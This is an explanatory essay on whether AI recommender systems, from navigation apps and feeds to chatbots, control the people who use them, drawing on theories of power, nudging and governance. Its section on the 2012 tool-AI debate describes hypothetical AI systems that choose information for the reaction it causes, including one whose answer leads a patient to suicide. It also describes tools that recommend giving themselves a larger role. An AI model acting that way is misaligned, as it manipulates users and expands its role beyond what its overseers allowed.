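# Whether AI recommendations control people, and how to tell advice from steering

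## What recommender systems do, and what control means

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks options for a person, who then chooses. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) applies the term broadly, to social media feeds, online shops, navigation services, and generative AI, which writes answers on request. People can reject the suggestions of all these systems, but scholars disagree about whether such suggestions can still amount to control.

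A person can receive several AI recommendations in an ordinary day. A woman is driving to the dentist, and her phone recommends the ring road instead of her usual bridge. In the waiting room she searches for the side effects of a drug and opens the second result. She then spends ten unplanned minutes on a social media feed. In the evening she asks a chatbot whether to accept a job in another city, and it recommends asking for more money first. Nobody forces her to do any of this, and she could take the bridge, open the ninth result, close the feed or ignore the chatbot.

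### How each system produces its suggestion

A navigation app represents the road network as a graph, a set of points joined by links. In Google Maps, the points are stretches of road and the links are the turns between them. The software predicts how long each stretch will take and searches for the path with the shortest total time. The predictions combine live traffic with past patterns (Lau, 2020, *Google Maps 101*). Traffic on a northern California freeway may move at 65 miles an hour at six in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon, so a driver who leaves at three needs a forecast for the roads they will reach at four. Road quality and directness also affect the choice of route.

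People often don't drive the fastest route. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes an attempt to learn what else drivers care about. Inverse reinforcement learning takes the trips people made and searches for scores on each piece of road that would make those trips the best available. The training data contained about 110 million trips. On separate test trips across the world, the fastest predicted route exactly matched the driven route about 39% of the time. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 43%, and the learned model reached about 50%. In Nottingham, the model corrected a map error that marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes.

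These percentages compare a computed route with a recorded one, and a single different side street counts as a miss. They do not measure how often drivers follow the app's directions. The drivers also had navigation running when Google recorded them, so some of what the model learned as their preference may be the app's earlier advice.

A search engine starts from a much larger store, hundreds of billions of pages and other items in Google's case, and ranks a few of them. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* describes the steps. Software first interprets the query, so a search for how to "change" a laptop's brightness also finds a page on how to "adjust" it. It scores pages for relevance (whether the words of the query occur in the headings, for example), for quality (whether prominent sites link to the page) and for ease of use. Results also depend on the user's past searches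 and location. A search for "football" brings up the Chicago Bears in Chicago and soccer in London. Other people's behaviour affects the order too. According to a court ruling quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, Google trains one component, Navboost, on 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide.

With a feed, nobody types a query. The software has to work from what the person did before. X, the social network that used to be Twitter, has published an outline of its main feed. The software gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network, and a model predicts how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists fifteen such responses in the January 2026 release. They include liking, replying, sharing and lingering, and also muting, blocking and reporting. The post's score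 is a weighted combination of the predictions, in its simplest form a sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Each p is the predicted probability of one response, and each w is the weight that the company gives it.

The weights can change which post ranks first. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that in the code Twitter released in 2023, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets. As an example with invented probabilities, a user has a 20% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, while for post B the chances are 4% and 3%. Post A scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37, and post B scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.83. Post B ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like post A. If the company valued a reply at only one retweet, the scores would be 0.11 and 0.05,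 and post A would rank first, even though the user's behaviour was the same.

A chatbot's language model generates an answer piece by piece rather than ranking a stored list. At each step, it computes which continuations are probable given the question and the text so far. Developers train the model on a large body of text, then adjust it towards answers that raters preferred. The text it generates is still selective, because the answer about the job includes some considerations, omits others, and puts one course of action first.

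The boundaries between these systems are getting less clear. *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026) announces a Google Maps feature that answers questions in conversation. A user can ask for a table for four at seven, convenient for friends coming from another part of town, and the software uses her past searches to favour vegan restaurants. The update also tells drivers about tradeoffs between routes, such as a toll on a faster road.

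### Whose goal the system serves

A recommender system's objective is the quantity its makers build or train it to increase, such as minutes saved or minutes watched. Engagement is measured use, such as clicks, watch time and return visits. A route search that minimises travel time has a different objective from a feed that ranks posts by predicted likes and replies. Both objectives are stand-ins for what the user wants, and either can be a good or a bad one.

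A recommendation may also reflect what someone other than the user wants. *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi) distinguishes four parties with an interest in a recommendation: the users, the providers of the items (such as hotels on a booking site), the platform and society at large. Their interests can conflict. If a user would leave a platform after meeting their perfect match, the platform would lose that user by recommending the match. Online shops often favour less popular products over ones their own models rate as more relevant to the customer, because they want to sell the whole catalogue.

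| | Navigation app | Search engine | Feed | Chatbot that advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The driver picks the destination; the company defines a good route | The searcher types the query; the company defines a good result | Mostly the platform, through its weights | The user asks; the developer defines a good answer through training |
| How many options does the person see? | One main route, often with a few alternatives | A page of results, with many more behind it | A stream of posts, one after another | Often one answer, which may contain several options |
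| Can the person check afterwards? | Partly: she knows when she arrived | Partly: she can judge the pages she opened | Hardly: she stated no goal to check against | It depends: soon for a recipe, perhaps never for a career |
| Does the system learn from the response? | Yes, from locations and routes taken | Yes, from queries and clicks | Yes, from likes, replies, blocks and time spent | It can, if developers train later versions on ratings or conversations |
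| Who pays? | Often advertisers; many apps cost the driver nothing | Mainly advertisers | Mainly advertisers | Subscribers and businesses; on some services, advertisers |

Even a recommended route is hard to check. The woman learns that the ring road took her 31 minutes, but not how long the bridge would have taken that morning, so she cannot tell whether the app saved her time. The app's operator has much better information. Google's *How navigation data makes Maps better for everyone* states that the company collects each driver's location and route during navigation and uses them, alone or combined with other people's, to suggest faster alternatives. It also mentions advertisements that drivers see while navigating.

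Advertisers can pay a company without choosing the results it shows. Google states that nobody can pay for a better place in its ordinary search results and that it labels advertisements and shows them separately. Even if Google's account of itself is accurate, the company can still have a stake in where people click. The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, argues that Google's ranking steers traffic in ways that promote the use of Google's own applications and so raise the value of its advertising space.

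### Influence, power and control

Influence is any effect of a recommendation on what a person does, believes or wants. Power is the capacity to change what others do, whether or not anyone uses it. Control is a narrower kind of influence, in which someone or something sets a goal for another's behaviour, observes the behaviour and corrects departures from the goal.

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the standard starting definition of power in *The Concept of Power* (1957). A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". Dahl illustrates this with traffic. A man on a street corner who silently commands all drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends traffic left or right at a junction where most cars go straight ahead does have power over the drivers.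 The definition is counterfactual, meaning it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

Dahl turns the comparison into a number. Let p₁ be the probability that B does something if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power is then

M = p₁ − p₂

In Dahl's example, a student has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor politely asks him to read it and the chance stays the same, M, the change in probability, is zero. If the professor threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.98. The action must come before the response, and the two people must be connected in some way. Intention doesn't matter. A father whose requests to mow the lawn reliably send his son off swimming has a kind of negative power over the boy.

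Two features of this account limit its use for recommender systems. Dahl confines power to relations among people and human groups, so any power an app has belongs to the company behind it. Dahl also uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably in the essay, while granting that other purposes require distinguishing them. M measures only the size of an effect, not whether anyone was aiming at it or would have acted again if it had not occurred.

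The definition of control adds elements that Yeung takes from Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin, scholars of regulation. They find three components in any control system: a way of setting standards or targets, a way of gathering information, and a way of changing behaviour to meet the target. A thermostat, for example, has a set temperature, a thermometer, and a switch that turns the heating on when the room gets too cold.

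The drive to the dentist shows how a suggestion can influence someone without controlling her. Suppose the woman would take the ring road on one morning in ten without the app, and on six in ten when the app suggests it. M is then 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which is a large effect. But she still controls the trip, because she chose the target, reaching the dentist by nine, and the app adjusts its advice to fit it. If she ignores the suggestion and heads for the bridge, the app calculates a new route from where she is and no longer suggests the ring road.

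This would change if the city wanted a third of the traffic off the bridge and the app's operator agreed to count the cars and adjust its suggestions until that happened. Someone other than the drivers would then be setting a target for their behaviour, observing it and correcting it. The woman's phone might still show her exactly the same ring road. Because the target is for traffic as a whole, the operator would not need to care what she in particular did, as long as enough other people complied.

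Yeung goes further and treats even ordinary rerouting as a self-contained control loop, in which the software continuously revises both the standard and the means of getting the driver to meet it. The disagreement is about which standard counts. If it is the suggested route, a driver who turns off has rejected it, and the software adjusts to her choice. If it is a quick arrival, it was her own goal from the start, at least as long as the operator ranks routes by what she cares about.

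### Nudges and choice architecture

Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from behavioural economics. Choice architecture is the way options are presented to people, including their order, the default and the wording. Thaler and Sunstein popularised the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They define a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any options or significantly changing economic incentives. In their cafeteria example, putting the fruit in front of the chocolate cake is a nudge, but banning the cake or doubling its price would not be.

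Yeung uses the idea to separate two kinds of software. Some systems make the decision themselves, such as a payday lender's program that decides on a loan with no further human involvement. Others, including recommender systems, guide a decision that the person still makes. The order of search results is a nudge on Thaler and Sunstein's definition if it predictably changes which pages people open. Their definition leaves open whom a nudge benefits, so it would also cover the manager putting the cake in front because cake has a higher profit margin. Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for a nudge that software personalises and keeps updating from data about the person.

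### Where the views part

One view is that a suggestion people can refuse is not control, however many people accept it. Another is that arranging people's choices is power over them, even when they can refuse every option. A third is that the danger comes from systems that learn to change what their users want to fit the system's objective.

The first two views disagree about whether the woman was free of control simply because she could have taken the bridge, or whether it also matters how likely she was to take it and whether she had any means of judging the advice. They also disagree about whether unused power, such as a platform's ability to reorder a feed tomorrow, counts as control. The last view raises a difficulty for both. Advice serves a person's own goals, while steering moves her towards someone else's, so telling them apart requires goals that the system did not produce. If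 months of scrolling have helped to form the woman's tastes, it is unclear whether her satisfaction with the feed counts in its favour.

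## The view that a suggestion one can refuse is not control

A driver who uses a navigation app has already decided where to go, and she can leave the suggested route whenever she likes. For this reason Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, treats GPS as a model of a good nudge. He writes that it shows people the best way to a destination they prefer and imposes no "sanction or costs if you refuse to do what it says". It helps people reach their own goals more easily, a benefit he calls navigability. A driver who is neither biased nor weak-willed can still gain from it, since she may not know the roads.

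The user also judges whether the help was good. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, explains that many nudges aim to improve people's lives by their own standards. In one group of cases, people already have a clear preference and the nudge helps them satisfy it, as with the woman who wants to reach the dentist by nine.

People can also prefer not to choose. In *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, Sunstein describes a taxi driver who asks a passenger which route to take to the airport. Many passengers would dislike the question, because knowing the way is the driver's job and thinking about it takes a little effort. If leaving the route to someone else can itself be a choice, then a woman who follows her phone's directions without thinking about them hasn't necessarily lost control of the trip.

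Combined with the usual case for competition, the argument has four steps:

1. The user sets the goal, and the system only suggests a means to it.
2. The suggestion removes no options.
3. Refusing it costs the user little or nothing.
4. A user whom the suggestions serve badly can change advisers or do without one.

Suppose the operator of a navigation app had its own reasons for wanting drivers on the ring road. A driver who preferred the bridge would take it anyway, and the operator could not bring her back. If the operator kept pushing the ring road, she would switch to a rival app. It could keep its users only by suggesting what they wanted, so their goals would determine what the app suggested. Control requires the ability to correct departures from a target, and here only the driver has that ability.

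Sunstein has since extended the idea to AI. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) argues that "choice engines", AI software that helps consumers choose, could make up for missing information and behavioural biases while preserving autonomy. He insists on a high degree of freedom of choice because consumers care about different things. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues similarly hope that algorithms can be "thought partners" that bring people closer to what they would choose after their most careful thought.

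But Sunstein doesn't claim that an influence is harmless just because a person can refuse it. His defence of the GPS depends on the driver's goal and how easily she can refuse, as well as on her right to turn off the route. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he proposes that manipulation is influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". According to the publisher's description of his book *Manipulation* (2025), which contains that chapter, choice sometimes gives people only an illusion of freedom. In the chapter *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he also accepts that choice engines might show behavioural biases of their own.

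### What "easy to refuse" requires

Thaler and Sunstein require a nudge to be "easy and cheap to avoid", but they admit that they have no clear definition of "easily avoided". In *Salvaging the concept of nudge* (2013), the bioethicist Yashar Saghai tries to provide one. He argues that an influence preserves freedom of choice under two conditions. It must leave the person's options as they were or add to them, and the person must be able to resist it easily if she doesn't want what it promotes.

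"Easily" means with almost no effort. The person must be able to notice the pressure and stop the impulse it sets off, and neither the influence nor the circumstances may seriously weaken those abilities. Saghai lists time pressure, stress, fatigue, anxiety, distraction, mental load and submission to perceived authority as the usual causes of such weakening. For policies that affect many people, he applies the test to an average member of the group, who has no special skill at spotting tricks.

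One of Saghai's examples is a television advertisement for a drug, in which a monotonous voice reads out the side effects while the screen shows butterflies and happy people. Viewers keep every option they had, and some see through the advertisement, but resisting it takes effort. Saghai calls this kind of influence a behavioural prod and reserves "nudge" for influences that people can easily resist. He argues that marketers often prefer prods because choosing the weaker method conflicts with maximising profit.

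On this account, the same suggestion can be easy to refuse in one setting and hard in another. At her kitchen table, the woman has time to compare the ring road with the bridge. In heavy traffic, she hears an instruction a few seconds before the turn. If she knows the area, she can ignore it and drive on. A visitor can ignore it too, but then won't know where to go next.

In a reply to critics, *The concept of nudge and its moral significance* (2013), Saghai discusses a problem close to the visitor's. He divides resistance into recognising a conflict with one's goals and resolving it. His example is a political campaign that spins statistics to discredit a candidate. A voter senses that something is wrong and withholds belief, but knows too little about statistics to work out what the figures show. The voter may then fall back on a misleading rule of thumb, so refusing bad advice is of limited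 use to someone who has nothing better to go on.

Writers disagree about whether people must be able to notice the influence itself to resist it easily. De Marco and Douglas, writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, imagine that Giovanni secretly nudges a diner, Liliana, towards chocolate pudding. She feels tempted, remembers her diet and takes the salad. They argue that she resisted easily, although she had no easy way of discovering the nudge. Saghai's division into recognising and resolving a conflict fits this case better than his original wording does, since Liliana did notice that the pudding conflicted with her diet. Similarly, a hidden ranking rule doesn't by itself make a recommender system's suggestion hard to refuse, because a user with a firm goal can refuse it without knowing how the ranking works.

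The requirement that every option remain also needs some interpretation, because no app can display every possible route. Saghai agrees with one critic that removing trivial options can help people decide. He argues that the serious losses are of options that lead to further options. Having fewer universities to choose from can close off careers, for example, while having fewer brands of toothpaste hardly matters. If a chatbot leaves out a possible career, the user may never think of it, even though it is still available. *It’s all Cass Sunstein’s default*, in strategy+business, describes algorithmic suggestions on social media as defaults that make alternatives difficult to find.

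### Google Maps as a model for AI

The same idea became important in a 2012 debate about advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which displays a route that the user can follow, change or discard.

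Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that start with the same calculation: which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then displays that action, its likely consequences and other actions that score well, while the agent carries the action out. The tool's instructions don't make the display a way of increasing the quantity, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception. He thought nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and that a vastly more intelligent system probably could too.

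Replying for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) argued that human approval protects people less than it seems to, because they often can't check the plan. If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue why a pawn should move, a complete answer would contain billions of possible sequences of moves. A system might also propose a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, and no human could verify that the protein would fold as predicted.

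Requiring an understandable plan creates a different difficulty, because the software must then predict how people will react to its explanations. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the disease is gone at no cost. The system only gave information, but it chose that information because of what the patient would do with it.

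In the comments, Karnofsky proposed that a fixed procedure, with no goal of its own, should print the plan and answer questions about it. People would examine the plan and adjust the program until the results looked safe, and only then carry the plan out. Yudkowsky doubted that a superhuman planner could explain itself without working out which statements would make people understand. So they disagreed about whether a program can keep its reporting separate from its search for the best result.

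Existing recommender systems differ in whether their output depends on people's reactions. A basic route search scores roads by travel time, which doesn't depend on how the driver will react to the display. X's feed selects posts for their predicted effect on the person who sees them, and training on raters' preferences likewise ties a chatbot's wording to people's reactions. This alone doesn't make a feed or a chatbot manipulative, since a good teacher also chooses words for their effect. But Karnofsky's reason for expecting no tricks applies to the route search and not to the feed or the chatbot.

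### Whether tools remain tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen accepts that tool AIs might be safer but doubts that people will keep using them, because customers want results rather than advice. A driver would rather reach her destination without driving than receive excellent directions. Human approval is also slow. If a person takes up half the time needed for a trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the whole process.

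People also check less as they come to trust a tool, and they may eventually have little to contribute. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later, people mainly picked among moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the move to agents, but expects the commercial pressure to persist.

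*Tools want to become agents* (2014) adds that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend giving itself a larger role, since it may be the most capable resource its user has. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that laboratories are deliberately making AI more agentic because users want it, and that training AIs to be more effective also tends to make them more agentic.

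Most of this concerns which systems people will build. A car that drives itself to the dentist isn't making a suggestion, so it doesn't counter a claim about suggestions. The decline in checking is a stronger objection, because it can happen while the system still only advises. A user who accepts every suggestion unread can still refuse, but that ability no longer filters out bad advice. Competition could make this worse, since a service that requires less attention may win customers from one that encourages checking.

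### Users without a goal, a way to judge or an alternative

The argument is weakest when a person opens a feed with nothing particular in mind. Saghai holds that his test of easy resistance doesn't apply when someone has no prior preference and the influence creates one, because the test depends on what she would do if she *didn't* want the thing. He concludes that such influences aren't nudges, though they may not be substantially controlling either. A defender can reply that the user chose to open the feed, chose many of the accounts in it, and may want to be surprised. That is a fair answer for someone who wants ten minutes of entertainment, but it is less convincing if she stays for another hour. Sunstein's taxi passenger let the driver choose the route but named the airport, while the feed's user lets the software choose the destination too.

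A user with a clear goal may still be unable to tell whether the advice served it. Suppose one navigation app's routes are two minutes slower on average than another's, and the woman's journey times with either app vary from day to day with a standard deviation of about six minutes. If she makes n trips with each app, the standard error of the difference between her two averages is 6 × √(2/n) minutes. She would need 72 trips with each app, or 144 in all, for the two-minute gap to be twice the standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. Few people would record that many trips.

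Defenders have a good answer in this case. She doesn't have to run the comparison herself, because reviewers can test both apps over thousands of journeys and publish the results. Losing two minutes is also a poor example of domination. People rely on doctors and mechanics whose work they can't fully assess, without concluding that these experts control them. The answer works less well for personal advice, because nobody can observe how the woman's life would have gone if she had taken the job in the other city.

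The threat to leave also means little if users have nowhere better to go. Rival services may all pursue the same objective, and companies can make leaving hard. Next Big Idea Club's *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, a summary of *Manipulation*, describes "sludge", needless barriers such as endless forms that make it hard to escape a bad deal. Sunstein counts such designs as manipulation, so they don't contradict his view, because services that use them fail his condition that refusal be easy.

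In *Every step you take, we'll be watching you* (2020), the philosophers William Hebblewhite and Alexander Gillett point out that drivers must often disclose their location to get useful GPS directions, and that frequent use makes constant tracking seem normal. They also argue that habitual users lose navigation skills, so that refusing gets harder over time. Neither effect means that the app takes drivers anywhere they didn't want to go, but both make it harder to do without, so gradually that a driver considering one trip wouldn't notice. Without rejecting navigation apps, they want designers to separate the directions from the tracking.

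Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that even a choice engine with an opt-out steers people towards choices they wouldn't have made on their own. That objection is too broad, because it applies to any useful advice, including a friend's warning that the bridge is closed. It is stronger when a choice engine corrects a supposed bias, because its designers must then decide which of a person's choices are mistakes.

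### What evidence would refute the view

If control is defined so that anyone able to refuse is not under it, no evidence could refute the view. The four-step argument is more useful because it makes predictions. It is compatible with a high following rate (the share of recommendations that people act on), since people would also follow an app that served them perfectly. But it predicts that people will follow recommendations less often, or leave the app, when the advice gets worse by their own standards.

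A service could test whether competition protects users by making its recommendations slightly worse for a random group of consenting users over several months. If those users stayed as long as everyone else, competition would not be protecting them from losses of that size. The evidence would be strongest if a better service were available and switching took only a minute.

A second test could show whether a suggestion is hard to resist or only hard to judge. Researchers could recruit drivers who want the quickest route, suggest one that takes five minutes longer, and give half of them the true times for both routes. If only the drivers without the times followed the suggestion, it would be easy to resist but hard to judge, and publishing the times would solve much of the problem. If the informed drivers also took the slower route, and had no other reason to prefer it, even a GPS suggestion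 would fail Saghai's test.

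## The view that arranging choices is power even when refusal is free

A person who can refuse every suggestion still chooses from options that someone else has arranged. Yeung argues that arranging them is a way of regulating people. She calls software coercive when it makes the decision itself, as the payday lender's program does. She also counts software that only guides a decision as control, because it presents the decision so that the person will tend to choose what the designer prefers. She calls this kind of control "soft", but thinks it can be extraordinarily strong.

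Search ranking is one of Yeung's main examples. She writes that searchers could look through hundreds of thousands of results but are likely to visit only the first page or two, so the company that orders the results strongly influences which pages they consider, even though it hides none of them. Yeung takes this claim from earlier legal scholarship and doesn't measure the effect herself. She also cites figures for Facebook's feed from 2015, when the average user could have seen about 1,500 posts a day and looked at about 300. The ranking largely determined which 300 they saw, and users who wanted to choose for themselves would have had to go through all 1,500.

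Yeung then compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Neither compels the driver, who can take the hump fast if she accepts the jolt, and can ignore the app. But the hump is the same for everyone, so it also slows an ambulance. The app's guidance depends on the driver's location and the traffic, and it changes as soon as she leaves the suggested route. This constant adjustment makes it a hypernudge, and Yeung thinks it makes the nudge more powerful as well as more precise.

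### Two readings of a new route

Suppose the woman driving to the dentist ignores the turn for the ring road and heads for the bridge. Her phone immediately gives her a new instruction. Yeung sees a control loop here, while a defender of the GPS would say the driver has overruled the software, which is now helping her reach the dentist over the bridge.

The loop can't settle the matter, because both readings include it. What settles it is the quantity that the software corrects. Suppose the app ranks routes by

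cost = T + λB

where T is the driver's remaining time in minutes, B is 1 for a route over the bridge and 0 for any other route, and λ (lambda) is a penalty in minutes that the operator has put on the bridge for its own reasons. From where she is now, the bridge takes 14 minutes and turning back to the ring road takes 17. If λ is 0, the app directs her over the bridge. If λ is 5, the bridge costs 19 and the app tells her to make a U-turn. The software observes, compares and corrects in both cases, but only the penalty turns the correction towards a target that isn't hers.

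If λ is 2, the bridge route comes to 16, which is still less than 17, so on this trip the app would behave exactly as if there were no penalty. The woman could ignore its suggestions for months without discovering the penalty, unless she happened to make trips where the two routes took nearly the same time and she had reliable times for both.

By this standard, ordinary rerouting is a service to the driver. The economist Stuart Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, describes it as repeated nudging towards "the choice architect's objective". But he also writes that such a system aims to get the driver there as quickly as possible, which is also her objective. Mills repeats, without further evidence, a claim from a book by Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger that Google Maps deliberately sends some drivers on worse routes to gather data about under-mapped roads. If it is true,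 Yeung's reading fits those trips.

Her case is stronger for a slower loop in the background, in which the driver's movements also go back to the company. The company can store them, use them for other purposes and adjust the software based on what all its users do. It sets the standard in this loop because it decides which changes to the software count as improvements. Drivers influence the result only through their data or by leaving.

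### Systems that stand between people

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, considers a wider class of systems. He calls software an algorithmic intermediary if people communicate or deal with each other through it and it adapts to what they do. Social media, search engines, online marketplaces and chatbots all qualify. A model that only informs someone's decision, such as an epidemic forecast, does not qualify. A navigation app is a borderline case because it mostly connects a driver with a road network but also passes on reports from other drivers' phones.

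Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes, and he thinks intermediaries let their owners shape all three. A search algorithm can make a shop succeed or fail. A platform's design determines which replies people can give each other, and a feed affects what they believe and want. Intermediaries also give users power over one another, for instance when a platform makes harassment easy.

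Lazar compares laws and walls to the banks of a river, because they set limits within which people deal with each other directly. He compares an intermediary to the bonds between the water molecules, because the relationship can only take forms that its software allows. Human go-betweens have always had some of this power. Iago destroys Othello's marriage by managing what Othello hears and believes, but he can work on only a few people at a time. Law and language shape everyone's relationships, but they change slowly and no single person controls them. Lazar argues that algorithmic intermediaries combine the reach of law with Iago's ability to adapt. For example, Mark Zuckerberg's decision to reduce the spread of polarising politics on Facebook altered a system that structures the relations of billions of people.

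Lazar calls this governing, which he defines as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that make up an institution or community. A platform can often govern without threats, by leaving out the options it doesn't want people to have. In Horizons, Meta's virtual world, a boundary around each avatar makes groping impossible, so Meta needs no rule against it. Similarly, Lazar argues that training a chatbot's model to decline harmful requests is really a way of governing the user, though people usually describe it as governing the model. He adds that the model itself exercises power, since it interprets its developer's vague and overlapping principles in ways that nobody can fully foresee. Dahl confined power to people, so he would have assigned all of this power to the company.

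Lazar doesn't conclude that such power is wrong. Somebody has to set the terms on which people meet online, and a well-governed platform can protect its users from each other. He asks what the power is for, how its holders use it and who gave them the right to it. He thinks Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, often makes reasonable decisions through careful procedures, but that it lacks the authority to govern because it exists only by the company's decision.

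In Lazar's clearest examples, software removes options, which a recommendation doesn't do. He also counts hypernudging as governing, but his argument for that depends on how much the nudges change what people do.

In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, a commentary on Lazar's lectures, Renée Jørgensen (2023) agrees that platforms govern but denies that they do so in a new way. Law also works by leaving options out. Until 1974, for example, American women were not eligible for credit in their own names. Jørgensen distinguishes options that exist only because a social practice creates them, such as marrying or scoring a touchdown, from general-purpose options, such as speaking or selling. Whoever runs the practice can completely withdraw the options it creates, but people find ways around limits on general-purpose ones. During the Chinese protests of 2022 and 2023, people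 held up blank sheets of paper, and their supporters online got past the censors' filters by repeatedly posting the characters for "good", "yes" and "correct".

Her distinction also helps show who can refuse a recommendation. When the woman searches for her drug's side effects, opening a page is a general-purpose option, since she could type in its address or use another search engine. A clinic that has written such a page can get a place among the top results only from the search company. The clinic can't refuse its ranking, so the argument that refusal is free applies to the searcher but not to the clinic.

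Jørgensen would ask what rights the governed have before asking who may govern them. She argues that users are entitled to influence the rules of the platforms where they spend their lives.

### Shaped wants and unused power

The idea that power can work without overcoming any refusal is older than AI systems. In *Power: A Radical View*, the social theorist Steven Lukes (2005) describes three views of power. Dahl and his allies studied decisions on which people openly disagreed and counted who prevailed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that people also exercise power by keeping issues from coming up for decision. A chatbot developer would do something similar if its product never mentioned a career that the user might have wanted. Lukes adds a third view, in which the powerful prevent grievances by shaping what people perceive, think and want.

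*Social Theory and the Problem of Power* (2013), on the site Social Theory Applied, quotes Steven Lukes's question whether the supreme exercise of power is to "get others to have the desires you want them to have". If it is, a person may follow suggestions willingly because someone has power over her, so her willingness doesn't prove that nobody does.

This is hard to demonstrate. Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, complained that an analyst who claims to know a group's "real" interests can dismiss the group's disagreement as false consciousness, so that no evidence counts against the theory. Lukes grants that talk of false consciousness can sound patronising, but thinks a theory of power needs the idea. Experiments on online platforms partly address Polsby's complaint. A company can show different feeds to two randomly chosen groups and compare what they want afterwards, so nobody has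 to guess what people would otherwise have wanted. But the comparison wouldn't show which group's wants better matched its interests.

Lukes also corrected his earlier definition, which said that A exercises power over B by affecting B in a way that goes against B's interests. He now holds that power is a capacity, which its holder may never use, and that people can be powerful by advancing the interests of others. A navigation company could therefore have power over drivers while serving them all well.

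The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why unused power might still matter. On his republican account of freedom, one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices and nothing forces him to take that person's interests into account. A slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the slave's options last only as long as the master's goodwill. By the same reasoning, a platform that has ranked fairly for ten years would dominate its users if it could turn the ranking against them at any time and nobody could stop it. The parallel is inexact because the platform can only make options harder to find, not take them away as the master can, so a critic could deny that reordering a list is interference.

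Lazar sets Pettit's account aside because he thinks nobody can remove every possibility of interference, and prefers to reduce its probability. Suppose two companies could each rig a ranking unnoticed, and one has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year while the other has a 20% chance. On Lazar's account, users of the company with the 20% chance are much less free, whereas on Pettit's, both companies dominate their users until someone can check them. Performative power, a measure of how far a platform could move its users' behaviour by changing its algorithm, would measure each company's capacity but not the checks on it.

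### Librarians and friends

If arranging options is power, then a librarian who puts certain novels on the front table has power over readers, and so does a friend who recommends one. A defender of the view can accept this and reply that the librarian and the friend have little power and that it is well checked.

A change to a ranking can affect far more people than a librarian's table. Suppose the table raises the chance that a visitor borrows one of the novels from 10% to 40%. Dahl's M is then 0.3, and with 50 visitors a week the librarian causes 15 extra loans a week. A ranking change with an M of 0.01 would alter a million choices if it reached 100 million people. Yeung illustrates the difference in scale with her speed hump, which affects one or two vehicles at a time. In an experiment published in 2014, Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people to test whether emotions spread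 between users. Librarians also differ in their tastes, so their preferences partly cancel out across a country, while one company's change serves the same aim everywhere.

The woman's friend may know her far better than any feed's software does, so personal knowledge alone doesn't distinguish a platform from a friend. But she also knows him. If he has always hated big cities, she can discount his advice about the job. Users rarely know anything comparable about a ranking, because each sees one screen while the company can compare how millions of people respond to many versions. Yeung adds that leaving out relevant information can deceive people, and that they can hardly ever detect it. Personalisation makes detection harder. A newspaper editor may also reach millions, but every reader gets the same front page, so critics can see what the editor left out.

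Friends and librarians are also easier to hold to account. The woman can ask her friend for his reasons, and he may lose her trust if he advised her for his own benefit. A public librarian answers to an employer. By contrast, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power*, Lazar argues that private bodies have never held so much authority over so many people.

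Companies can reply that their users agreed to the terms. Yeung cites an estimate that reading all the privacy policies a person accepts would take 244 hours a year. She also asks what a notice would need to disclose. A cafeteria could put up a sign explaining that it displays the healthier dishes more prominently, and customers who objected could eat elsewhere. But telling users only that its algorithm serves its commercial success wouldn't entitle Facebook to promote the election candidates it prefers. The legal scholar Eric Goldman trusts the market to produce better search engines when existing ones serve people badly. Yeung answers that people won't leave a search engine because of distortions they can't see, and that a few companies dominate the market.

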